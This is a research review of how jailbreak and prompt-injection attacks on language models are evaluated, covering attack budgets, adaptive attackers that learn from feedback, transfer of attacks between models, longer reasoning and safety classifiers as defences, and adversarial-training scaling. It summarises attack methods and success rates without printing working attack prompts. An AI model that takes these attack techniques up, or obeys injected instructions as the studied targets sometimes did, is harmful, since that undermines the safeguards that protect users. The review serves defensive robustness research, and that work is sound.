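The contest's success rates per submission are a poor measure of how well the defences work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when PromptGuard was on and 9.3% when it was off, but the filter probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded kept sending shorter versions, and the rates include those successes too.

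### Equal attempts with and without feedback

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, kept more of the set-up constant. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI system has to protect something, such as a previous user's password that a coding assistant must not reveal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, and every pairing ran five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and saw the earlier responses, while the defender started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

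| Attempts counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The abstract of Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 conference version gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts, which the later full text lowers slightly. Success was still rising at the cap.

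These are the same runs scored at different points, so the scenarios, attackers and defenders don't change. But an attacker on its fifteenth attempt has also seen 14 responses, so the table again mixes the effects of repetition and feedback. Across all three defenders, 3 of 945 first attempts (0.3%) succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, 15 attempts would break 4.7% of cases. Jain and colleagues measured 11.4%, which suggests that feedback helped. With only three first-attempt successes, though, the true first-attempt rate could be as high as 0.9%, and repetition alone would then break about 13% of cases.

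A separate control experiment distinguished the effect of feedback from that of repetition on three of the scenarios. Jain and colleagues showed one group of attackers their previous attempts and the responses, and hid both from another group. Each had 15 attempts. The attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and those without it in none, so repetition without feedback had no measurable effect in these scenarios.

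I would be careful about generalising from this. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 2 of its 18 runs with history, so the benefit of feedback depends on which model receives it. The history also included the attacker's own earlier prompts. Without them, a model may write nearly the same prompt 15 times, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding duplicates rather than from learning about the defender. A third group given its own prompts but no responses would show how much.

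The attackers mostly learned things specific to their target. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences unchanged. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the original model and 12% against the other two. A fixed test set made from attacks on one model could therefore make another look much safer than it is. However, sequences found against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

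Defenders can also use the history of earlier attempts. In another control, an Opus attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the defender had no memory of those attempts and in 17 of 54 when it did. This memory helps only if the attacker stays in one session, and a real attacker can often open a new one.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that small, subtle changes to an attack could be enough to get past many defences that had performed well against a fixed set of attacks. They therefore recommend adapting the attacks to each defence under test.

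### More attempts for an attacker that learns

Other experiments keep feedback on throughout and change only the number of attempts. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, evolved fake conversations that lead up to a harmful request. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the attacker model built on earlier conversations, favouring those with high scores. The table shows the share of 50 goals reached within 10, 50 and 100 attempts. (The paper's "ASR@4" refers to a harm score of at least 4, not to four attempts.)

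| Target | Score of 4 or 5, at 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5, at 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |

By the looser standard, a cap of ten attempts would have protected gpt-oss-120B on most goals and Qwen3-8B on none. By the strict standard, attempts 51 to 100 added 26 points against the strongest target, more than the 18 added by attempts 11 to 50. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' conclusion that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit therefore doesn't hold in that case.

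On gpt-oss-120B, 9 of the 36 goals still unbroken after ten attempts broke in the next 40, and 13 of the remaining 27 broke at a faster rate in the last 50. This late increase may be a sign of learning. In Feng and colleagues' account, each goal has a fixed chance of breaking per attempt, so the remaining goals would break ever more slowly. Llama 3.1 70B shows the same pattern less strongly. With so few goals, the increase could be chance, and running the same search with the scores hidden would be a better test.

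Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 attacks that had succeeded against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attacks worked on 70% of goals for GPT-5 and 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. They describe this as a large difference in robustness between providers. It could be, but they didn't search for new attacks against either model, so we don't know what 100 attempts with feedback would have achieved against Opus.

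The value of a larger budget depends on the attack as well as the target. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) tested five attacks that steer a conversation over several turns, first with up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with only ten and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of an attack called Chain of Attack fell from 81% to 46%, while that of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, stayed at about 24%. All five attacks react to the target's replies under both limits, so feedback doesn't determine how much an attack gains from more attempts. The attacks that lost most relied on backtracking or starting over, so the ban on restarts changed how they worked as well as how long they ran.

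### The search for a standard attack

Limbach and colleagues want a language-model equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers. They object that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* need manual work for each defence and an unrealistic amount of computation. Their own method needs only black-box access and trains an attacker model on pairs of prompts, one of which produced a more harmful answer than the other.

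They gave almost every attack they compared 512 answers from the target per request, and ran PAIR both with this budget and with its much smaller default. These are the results on 40 requests that the attacker hadn't trained on:

| Target | PAIR, default budget | PAIR, 512 answers | New attacker before training | New attacker after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 85% | 68% | 97% |
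| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 5% | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| The same, with an added filter | 3% | 0% | 20% | 57% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR with a bigger budget achieved most of what the trained attacker did. On the defended models, the bigger budget helped PAIR very little, and the improvement came from training. The last two columns nearly compare an unadapted attack with an adapted one at equal attempts, although the trained version also writes shorter prompts. The 512 answers exclude those used in training, so the adapted attacker had a larger total budget. Training would add little effort per request if spread over thousands of later requests, but it could be most of the effort for an attacker with one goal.

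It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from fitting the attack to one target. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, an attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0% of requests within 128 attempts. One trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%, and the untrained version on 27.5%. Training seems to have improved the attacker's general ability to get past refusals. Transfer worked poorly between models of very different robustness. Human checks lowered the success rates, but the trained attacker remained well ahead of the untrained one.

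A standard attack of this kind would make scores easier to compare, because every defence would face the same method of adapting and the same number of attempts. But it would not be designed with advance knowledge of the defence, which raised attack success against MELON by 19 points, so, like AutoAttack, it would serve best as a minimum test.

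## When the defender spends more computation per answer

A developer can use more computation for defense by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or by having a second model check every exchange. Attack success rates usually fall as a result. Each attempt may be less likely to work, or it may be just as likely to work but require more computation, so that an evaluation with a fixed budget stops after fewer attempts.

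Suppose each attempt to attack a model has a 5% chance of success. An attacker with 60 attempts then succeeds at least once 95% of the time, and one with 20 attempts does so 64% of the time. Suppose also that the evaluation allows a fixed total of FLOPs, enough for 60 attempts, and that the target's answers use nearly all of it. If the developer adds a step that triples the computation per answer and has no other effect, the same total allows only 20 attempts. The reported attack success rate drops from 95% to 64%, although each attempt still has a 5% chance of success.

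A defence that used no extra computation but cut the success probability from 5% to 1.7% would produce the same drop. In this table, one attempt on the undefended model uses one unit of computation.

| Defence | Success per attempt | Cost per attempt | ASR for 60 units | ASR at 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Costly and useless | 5% | 3 | 64% | 95% |
| Free and useful | 1.7% | 1 | 64% | 64% |
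| Costly and useful | 1.7% | 3 | 29% | 64% |

A test that fixes total computation can't distinguish the useless defence from the one that adds no computation. To tell them apart, the test must allow the same number of attempts against each.

The lower figure is realistic if a provider charges for all the computation, because an attacker then gets fewer attempts for the same money. But a provider may absorb the cost of its filters, and someone who has downloaded a model can skip the extra step. The effect also shrinks when the attacker's own models take up part of the budget. If they use half of it, tripling the target's computation only doubles the total used per attempt, which leaves 30 attempts and an ASR of 79%.

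### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) measured the first effect on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied how much they asked the models to reason, without training them against the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect. In the simplest task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with either 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

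Each attack had its own measure of effort:

| Attack | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|
| Many-shot prompts full of examples | Length in tokens |
| An attacker model that revises its prompt after each failure | Attempts, up to 25 |
| Soft tokens, which are vectors that a white-box attacker optimizes in place of words | Optimization steps, or the number or size of the vectors |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Number of insertions |

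The results form a grid that shows the attack success rate for each combination of the defender's reasoning computation and the attacker's effort. The researchers measured effort in the attacker's own units, so a model that reasoned longer still faced the full attack, which avoids the error in the worked example.

Some regions of the grid are grey because the researchers had too few samples there, so those regions give no evidence in either direction. The researchers could request a level of reasoning but could not control how much the model used, so some amounts rarely occurred.

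The charts for the attacker model have another problem. Their computation axis covers a whole series of attempts, up to the first success or the 25th failure. If it shows the total for the series, 25 failures will use more computation than a success on the first attempt, whether or not reasoning improves robustness. Part of the apparent benefit could then come from how computation is counted. The prompts full of examples don't have this problem, since each is a single input.

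On tasks with an unambiguous right answer, attack success mostly fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, at any fixed level of attacker effort. It sometimes rose first, because a model that reasoned very little could not do what the attacker wanted. For example, one attack tried to make the model answer with seven times the correct result, which requires solving the problem. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned enough.

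On misuse prompts, which ask for harmful help, the attacker model instead succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. It usually removed the stated bad intent early on, and the target then often gave information that its policy allowed but the judge still counted as help with the original request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between judge and policy, not to a lack of robustness. The attacker gets useful information either way, though their explanation may be a fair account of the model's behaviour. Longer reasoning did help on such requests against a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks, so the mismatch mattered most when the attacker could look for ways to exploit it.

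Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. A specification exists of what it should and shouldn't do.
3. It knows that specification.
4. It can apply the specification to the case at hand, even one unlike its training examples.

They argue that longer reasoning helps with the fourth condition but not the other three. Careful reasoning about a policy with a loophole may lead a model to answer.

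Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Attempts per success | Success per attempt | Success of prompts from other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
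| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The highest level roughly halved the success rate per attempt compared with the lowest. The differences among the middle three levels are probably noise, since there were only 20 successes at each.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" attack that made o1-mini reason less and so break more easily, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Long reasoning can fail too. At all but the lowest requested level of computation, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops in those cases, so spending more computation doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well.

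### Attackers with gradients or images

Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that the vision version of o1 misclassified 46% of a set of adversarial images with little reasoning and 39% with the most. They suspect that reasoning can't recover the right answer if the attack has already corrupted the model's internal representation of the image. They hypothesize that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training.

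They tested this on three related vision models with different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked images). A white-box attacker altered an image until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object. To add computation, they repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt and told the model to trust the text over the image. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed.

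| Model | Adversarial training | No description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, as McDonald and colleagues predicted. But most of its gain came from adding the description once, and the description contains the answer, so the model received new information as well as more computation. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is based on 12 test cases and could be chance. When the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image, the lightly trained model also improved, from 18.8 to 27.2 steps.

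A test on InternVL 3.5, a vision model that reasons at length, is better evidence because the extra computation was actual reasoning. Thousands of additional reasoning tokens per image significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. But some versions trained with the most weight on robustness gained little from longer reasoning, perhaps because training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. The final ICLR 2026 version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* recommends combining defences at training time with defences at answer time.

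### Reasoning models since o1

OpenAI gave few details of how it lengthened the models' reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a simple method on 12 open-weight models, cutting the reasoning off at a set number of tokens or inserting the word "Wait" to keep it going. As its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also became better at keeping a secret key. The models' handling of openly harmful requests barely changed, which agrees with OpenAI's results on misuse prompts.

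*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching on reasoning in Qwen-Flash, a commercial model working as an agent, made prompt injections more successful in nearly all scenarios. This is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found, possibly because they had explicitly told their models to ignore instructions in the data. For an ordinary injection in banking tasks, the success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but no better at recognizing it as an attack. OpenAI's arithmetic tests showed a similar rise at very low levels of reasoning.

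On harmful requests, the benefit of extra computation seems to depend on how hard the harm is to recognize. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, switched reasoning on and off in four open-weight models and collected 32 answers per prompt in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning made three models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Reasoning therefore traded safety for usefulness, or the reverse, without improving both. Reasoning after the first fifth rarely changed the outcome.

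*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) made harmful requests harder to recognize by spreading their parts through a long text. With 64,000 tokens of text, 15 models responded safely 95% of the time on average when the request was explicit, but only 40% to 45% of the time when they had to piece it together. More reasoning raised refusal rates here but didn't eliminate unsafe answers. This fits OpenAI's fourth condition, since the model has to work out what the request is before it can apply its policy.

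Reasoning can also give an attacker more to read. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, one model's robustness to injections fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They argue that this happens because each extra token, like each repeated attempt, is another chance to reveal something harmful. The danger depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a secret key succeeds if the key appears in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction may do no harm if the model considers it and then rejects it.

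Several other results are uneven. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tested GPT-5-mini at three effort levels on 50 requests, and its attack worked best at the middle level.

 

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) examined models trained on poisoned data. For one type of attack, raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 reasoning tokens reduced the attack's success by 12%, but success rose again at 4,096 tokens and above. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most held up better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Because the reasoning and non-reasoning models were different models, factors other than reasoning may have contributed to the difference.

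Small tests of whether extra reasoning helps the defender can easily mislead. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), injections succeeded in 5 of 12 cases without reasoning and 1 of 11 with it. In a follow-up, the difference reversed, with injections succeeding in 2 of 12 cases without reasoning and 3 of 12 with it.

### Costly defences and tests that stop too early

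Researchers have studied defences that compute more for each input for longer in image classification. Some "purify" an image by adjusting it in many small steps before classifying it, and others adjust the classifier itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defences with stronger attacks in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table gives the share of images the classifier still labelled correctly under attack, so higher is better.

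| Defence | Time per image, relative to no defence | Earlier test | Stronger test | Same classifier, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| One-step purification | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
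| ADP | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defenses made the classifier slightly weaker. ADP improved it the most, but several ordinary classifiers in the table did much better with no extra computation per image.

The defences' heavy use of computation was only one reason why the earlier tests were too optimistic. Many tests used attacks prepared on the undefended classifier, and some defences hid the gradients that an attack needs or added randomness. But the extra computation made these problems harder to find. With the most computationally demanding defence, the computation for 1,000 attack steps on the plain classifier is enough for only about two on the defended one, and Croce and colleagues used 1,000 steps to bring its accuracy down to 3.7%. To break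 ADP, they averaged 200 random runs at each of ten steps. They also had to process images in smaller batches to fit one of the tests on a single graphics card.

An attacker can sometimes develop an attack without running the full defence. HD takes 20 adjustment steps per image, but Croce and colleagues developed their attack on a five-step version and then used the results against the full version. Language models may have the same weakness. OpenAI's red-teamers transferred 80 prompts from lower reasoning levels to the highest level, where 19% of them worked, compared with about 4% of fresh attempts at that level.

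A spending cap can also distort results for AI agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on computing tasks with hidden malicious instructions, limiting each task to between $1 and $3 and between 20 and 60 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but the researchers warn against reading this as robustness because the cost limit had cut its runs short. The cap reduced the number of actions within an attempt, not the number of attempts. An agent that reaches the limit early may never encounter the malicious instruction or have time to follow it. A separate check for traces of an attack, such as changed files, gave 11.4% for the same model.

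### What safety classifiers cost

A defender can spend extra computation on filters to make a language model more robust. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's system, in which one classifier screens the user's input and another screens the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

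Cunningham and colleagues then compared an implementation of that design with three successors. The first reads each answer together with the question, which makes coded language easier to spot. The second sends everything through a small classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The third replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the signals the protected model already produces as it writes. They estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, such a probe needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

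Because the systems received different amounts of red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues report vulnerabilities per query. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computation relative to the first | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Per million queries |
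|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

If the original 23% applies to the first row, the last system adds only about 0.8% to the model's computation. The system that used the least computation also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, so how much computation a defender uses is a poor measure of its protection.

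The exact ranking is less certain. At the first system's rate, red-teamers would have found three or four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed. Outside the reward programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third system.

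The average overhead also understates how much computation the defender uses on an attack. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the large one, and about 10% of ordinary traffic goes on to the large one. If the large classifier uses one unit, an ordinary exchange uses about 0.43 units on average, while an attack that triggers both classifiers uses about 1.33, or about three times as much. An evaluator who counts the defence's computation towards the attack budget has to use the 1.33 figure.

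### Separating the two effects

Evaluators can separate the two effects by running the same attack with the defence on and off, for the same number of attempts, and recording how much computation each attempt uses. The success rate per attempt measures the first effect, and the number of successes per unit of computation reflects both.

Computation per successful attack is not enough by itself to judge a defence. In the invented example at the start of this section, an average success takes 20 units of computation without a defence, 60 with the defence that adds computation but doesn't work, and 59 with the one that works without adding any. Only the success rate per attempt distinguishes the two defences.

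In OpenAI's red-teaming, attacks succeeded on 9.1% of attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 4.4% at the highest. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would be 99.7% at the lowest level and 93% at the highest. If the highest level used ten times as much computation per answer, a figure invented for this example, a test that capped total FLOPs at the amount needed for 60 attempts at the lowest level would allow only six at the highest, and the result would be 24% instead of 93%. Nearly all of the drop from 99.7% to 24% would come from the cap.

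When goals differ in difficulty, a single average per attempt hides that variation, so evaluators should also plot ASR@k with and without the defence. If the curves coincide when plotted against attempts and separate only when plotted against cost, the defence has only made the attack more expensive. For reasoning models, the plot should use both the requested effort level and the number of tokens the model used. For agents, evaluators should report how many runs hit the spending limit and score them separately, since an unfinished run doesn't show that the agent would have resisted the attack.

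## What equal budgets for attacker and defender could mean

Evaluators can match budgets in two places. *Fair ASR* gives every attack the same limit of 100 target calls, which matches rival attacks with each other. These attacks all have the same job, so a difference in success at the same limit shows which of them does it better, at least in that unit. Two defences that face the same attack with the same limit are comparable for the same reason. Matching the attacker with the defender is harder to justify, because the two have different jobs and pay for them at different times. It could mean at least four things:

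- Equal calls or tokens. The two sides' models generate the same number of responses, or read and write the same number of tokens.
- Equal total computation. Each side may use the same number of FLOPs, including those for training.
- Equal growth. The budgets may differ, but if both sides double theirs, the attack success rate should stay where it was.
- Equally capable models. The model that writes the attacks is about as capable as the target, whatever either side spends.

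### Equal calls or tokens

In many jailbreak tests, the attacker and target already make the same number of calls. PAIR makes one attacker call for each answer from the target, so a test meets the condition whether each side makes five calls or 500. Requiring equal calls therefore does not set the attacker's limit, k.

An equal token budget would limit both sides, but it could stop one long before the other. *RvB* (2026) reports token counts for AI agents that attack a system or harden it against attack. The agents that only attacked used 0.59 million tokens, while a team that only defended used 6.25 million. If each side had been limited to 0.59 million, the attackers would have finished, but the defenders would have stopped less than a tenth of the way through. According to the paper, defenders on their own reason broadly about where the weaknesses might be. Giving them the attackers' logs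 significantly reduced the number of tokens they had to read, so the right budget ratio depends on what the defender knows. It also depends on the task, since a chatbot that refuses an elaborate request in one sentence may use fewer tokens than the attacker model that wrote the request.

### Equal total computation

A count of total computation can include training, which counts of calls and tokens leave out. But a developer trains the model once, while an attacker needs more computation for every input, so how the two totals compare depends on how many inputs the attacker tries to break.

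In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned small language models into spam filters and attacked them with GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of an email to make the filter misjudge it. The attack succeeded about half the time when it used one-millionth as much computation per email as the model's pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of general text). The team then applied adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as the attack on one email, after which the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

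The filter is equally robust whether an attacker tries one email, ten or 1,000, but the ratio between the two budgets changes. This defender has spent ten times as much as the attacker after one email, the same amount after ten, and one hundredth as much after 1,000.

In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave (2024), who runs FAR.AI and worked on the study, described early results in which defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack. The published charts, at least, measure the defender's computation over a complete training run and the attacker's over a single input. An equal limit on computation measured this way would leave the defender with very little training, but this way of measuring is arbitrary.

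### Equal growth

Equal growth avoids the problem of comparing totals. It asks only how much more an attacker needs when the defender spends more. Howe and colleagues measured this on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, in sizes from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. Their adversarial training worked in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG and add the results to a pool.
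2. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool.
3. Save a copy of the model, then repeat with a stronger attack.

The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest through five, to keep the computation similar. For the saved copies, the researchers estimated how much computation an attacker would need per input to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic axes the results can be summarised by a straight line for each model size:

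A = c · D^s

If doubling the computation spent on adversarial training also doubles the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, neither side gains when both double their computation. Howe and colleagues found that the attack computation needed less than doubled at every model size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled theirs.

If the slope is 0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, then when the defender doubles its training, the attack needs √2, or about 1.41, times as much computation to stay at 2%. An attacker that has also doubled its budget has about 1.41 times the computation it needs. The defender would have to quadruple its training to double the computation the attack needs.

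The next table continues the doubling. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow roughly as a power of attack computation. The last column assumes, again for simplicity, that the odds are proportional to attack computation.

| Both budgets multiplied by | Attack computation needed for 2% | Attacker's surplus | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.8% |
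| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 7.5% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 40% |

The mismatch between one training run and one attacked input matters less here than it did for totals. Attacking 1,000 inputs instead of one makes A 1,000 times as large at every point, which moves the line up without changing its slope. The slope therefore still shows which side gains from equal growth, but the line's height can't show which side spends more overall. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has to attack 50 inputs on average for each success.

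In his 2024 talk, Gleave interpreted the relationship as proportional, so that doubling the training would double the budget an attacker needed. The final slopes are less favourable to the defender, and were even less so when the attack differed from the one used in training. Models trained against attack text at the end of the input could not reliably resist the same kind of text at the beginning, whatever their size.

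But larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. If developers move to larger models as they increase adversarial training, c rises along with D. With a slope of 0.5 at each model size, the defender keeps pace if c rises by a factor of 1.41 each time D doubles. Howe and colleagues conclude that attack could eventually require more compute than defence if the trend continues.

Canale (2026) reanalyzed their public data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, which makes it possible to estimate this effect. Canale calculated how much adversarial training a spam filter needs before a GCG attack of fixed length succeeds at most 10% of the time. This amount grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, up to 2.6 billion. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much adversarial training. But the attack takes about ten times as much computation on such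 a model, because every step runs the whole network. These figures imply a slope of about 1.7 across model sizes (1.3 to 2.4 using Canale's 95% interval), which favors the defender.

There are reasons to be cautious about this reversal. The smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have inflated the compute they used and made the larger models look efficient. The four smallest models did share one training recipe, but they are too few for a precise estimate. When trained on a weaker attack that used random tokens, no model got below 10%. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model. This makes sense if the developer would have built the model anyway, but not if they built it to improve robustness. Gleave pointed out that larger models are also more valuable to attack.

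All of this concerns a single defence, mostly on classifiers, while developers now combine several. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about FAR.AI's leaderboard, describes Gleave as fairly pessimistic about defences until recently.

Extra money does not seem to help attackers and defenders equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek v4 Flash on two kinds of security work. On hacking challenges, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. On questions about past intrusions, to be answered from system logs, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

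These were separate tasks with different scoring, so the attacker and defender never competed directly. When the model's spending limit on the defensive task doubled, it made only 11% more tool calls and probably left much of the extra money unspent. An evaluator who wants to test equal growth in spending therefore has to record how much each side spent, as well as its limit.

### Equally capable models

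A more capable attacker model can write better prompts with the same number of calls, so evaluators might match attacker and defender by capability instead of spending. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how the relative capability of attacker and target affects jailbreaks in more than 600 pairings. They removed the trained refusals from 22 open-weight models so that these would act as attackers. The 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each of four attacks had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the analysis used the most successful attack for each pair.

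The researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score into log-odds, logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)], and took the difference between attacker and target as the capability gap δ. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve:

logit(ASR) = k_δ · δ + b

The median curve had a slope of 1.73 and a b of −0.79. The slope is written k_δ here to distinguish it from the number of attempts. The table applies this curve to an attacker that scores 62%, as the strongest one in the study did.

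| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR@25 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 51% | 50% |
| 62% (equal capability) | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

When the two models are equally capable, the attacker succeeds on 31% of requests. This rate depends on the limit of 25 attempts and on the four attacks used, and Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks shift the curve. Evaluators who match the models' capability still have to choose k.

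A general test also does not measure how much work a developer put into safety. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and the median curve excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the computation used for safety training might be a better measure of defensive strength, but developers rarely publish it.

Attack ability can also change without much change in general ability. For instance, Limbach and colleagues' training made their attacker model much better at jailbreaks but probably did not raise its exam score to match. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialised attackers may not fit their curve, but note that these attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

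The curve is most useful for showing how a fixed attacker becomes less effective as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues assign human attackers a score of 89.8% and use the curve to predict that people will become less effective against future models. This is a long extrapolation because people use what they learn from one request in the next, and the attacks in the study did not.

### The argument for matching attacker and defender

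None of these definitions identifies a neutral budget, but someone could still defend parity as a useful convention. They could argue that a fair comparison holds resources equal, that any remaining difference then reflects the quality of the defence, and that real contests are close enough to equal for the result to matter outside the test.

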